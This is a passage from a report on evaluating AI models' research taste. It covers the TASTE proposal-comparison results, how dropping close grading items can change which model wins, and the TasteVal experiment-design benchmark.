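The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the others scored close to chance. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The 77% human figure comes from people who had discussed the proposals with a colleague, while each model judged them alone.

Fable 5's score differed greatly between types of pair. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have chosen the researchers' favourite in only about four of the other 18 pairs. Random guessing would do that badly less than 2% of the time.

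Baig and colleagues found a likely reason. The instructions asked graders not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, but models still did when both proposals answered the same question. When the researchers removed the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. Much of the models' disagreement with people therefore came from a consistent difference in criteria, which repeated runs would not average out.

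The lowest-scoring model matched about 41% of the labels. Random guessing on 92 pairs usually scores between 40% and 60%, so this result does not show that the model did worse than chance. A high score would not prove good judgement either, because the labels record which proposals researchers preferred, not which ones led to good research.

### Agreement and coverage

Dropping the uncertain items can change which model wins. Suppose an evaluator compares models A and B on 100 requests. On 20 of them nearly all graders agree, and A has the better answer to 14. The other 80 are close, and verdicts from a large panel show that B has the better answer to 48. If the evaluator keeps only the clear cases, A wins 70% of them, although B is better on 54 of the 100 requests.

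This could easily happen with real models. Model A might avoid obvious blunders while model B is better at the subtle work that graders find hard to judge. An evaluator can check for this by keeping the close items, paying for more grades on them, and reporting results for close and clear items separately. A funder can't drop its close cases and has to decide them by judgement or by lottery.

Narrowing the question has a similar drawback. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) avoids disagreement between graders by measuring research taste through the results of experiments. A model designs experiments on a set problem, a separate AI agent writes and runs the code, and the model uses the results to plan the next step. The measure of taste is how much computing a model needs to match an expert's score. Across eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95% confidence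 interval 1.15 to 4.37).

Sherburn defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. TasteVal gives everyone the same problem, so it doesn't test the ability to pick one. TASTE tests part of that ability with comparisons of which proposals are worth pursuing, but researchers initially agreed with each other on only 53% of them. A developer who relied on TasteVal alone would have a precise measure of how well a model investigates a problem, but wouldn't know whether the model can tell which problems are worth investigating.
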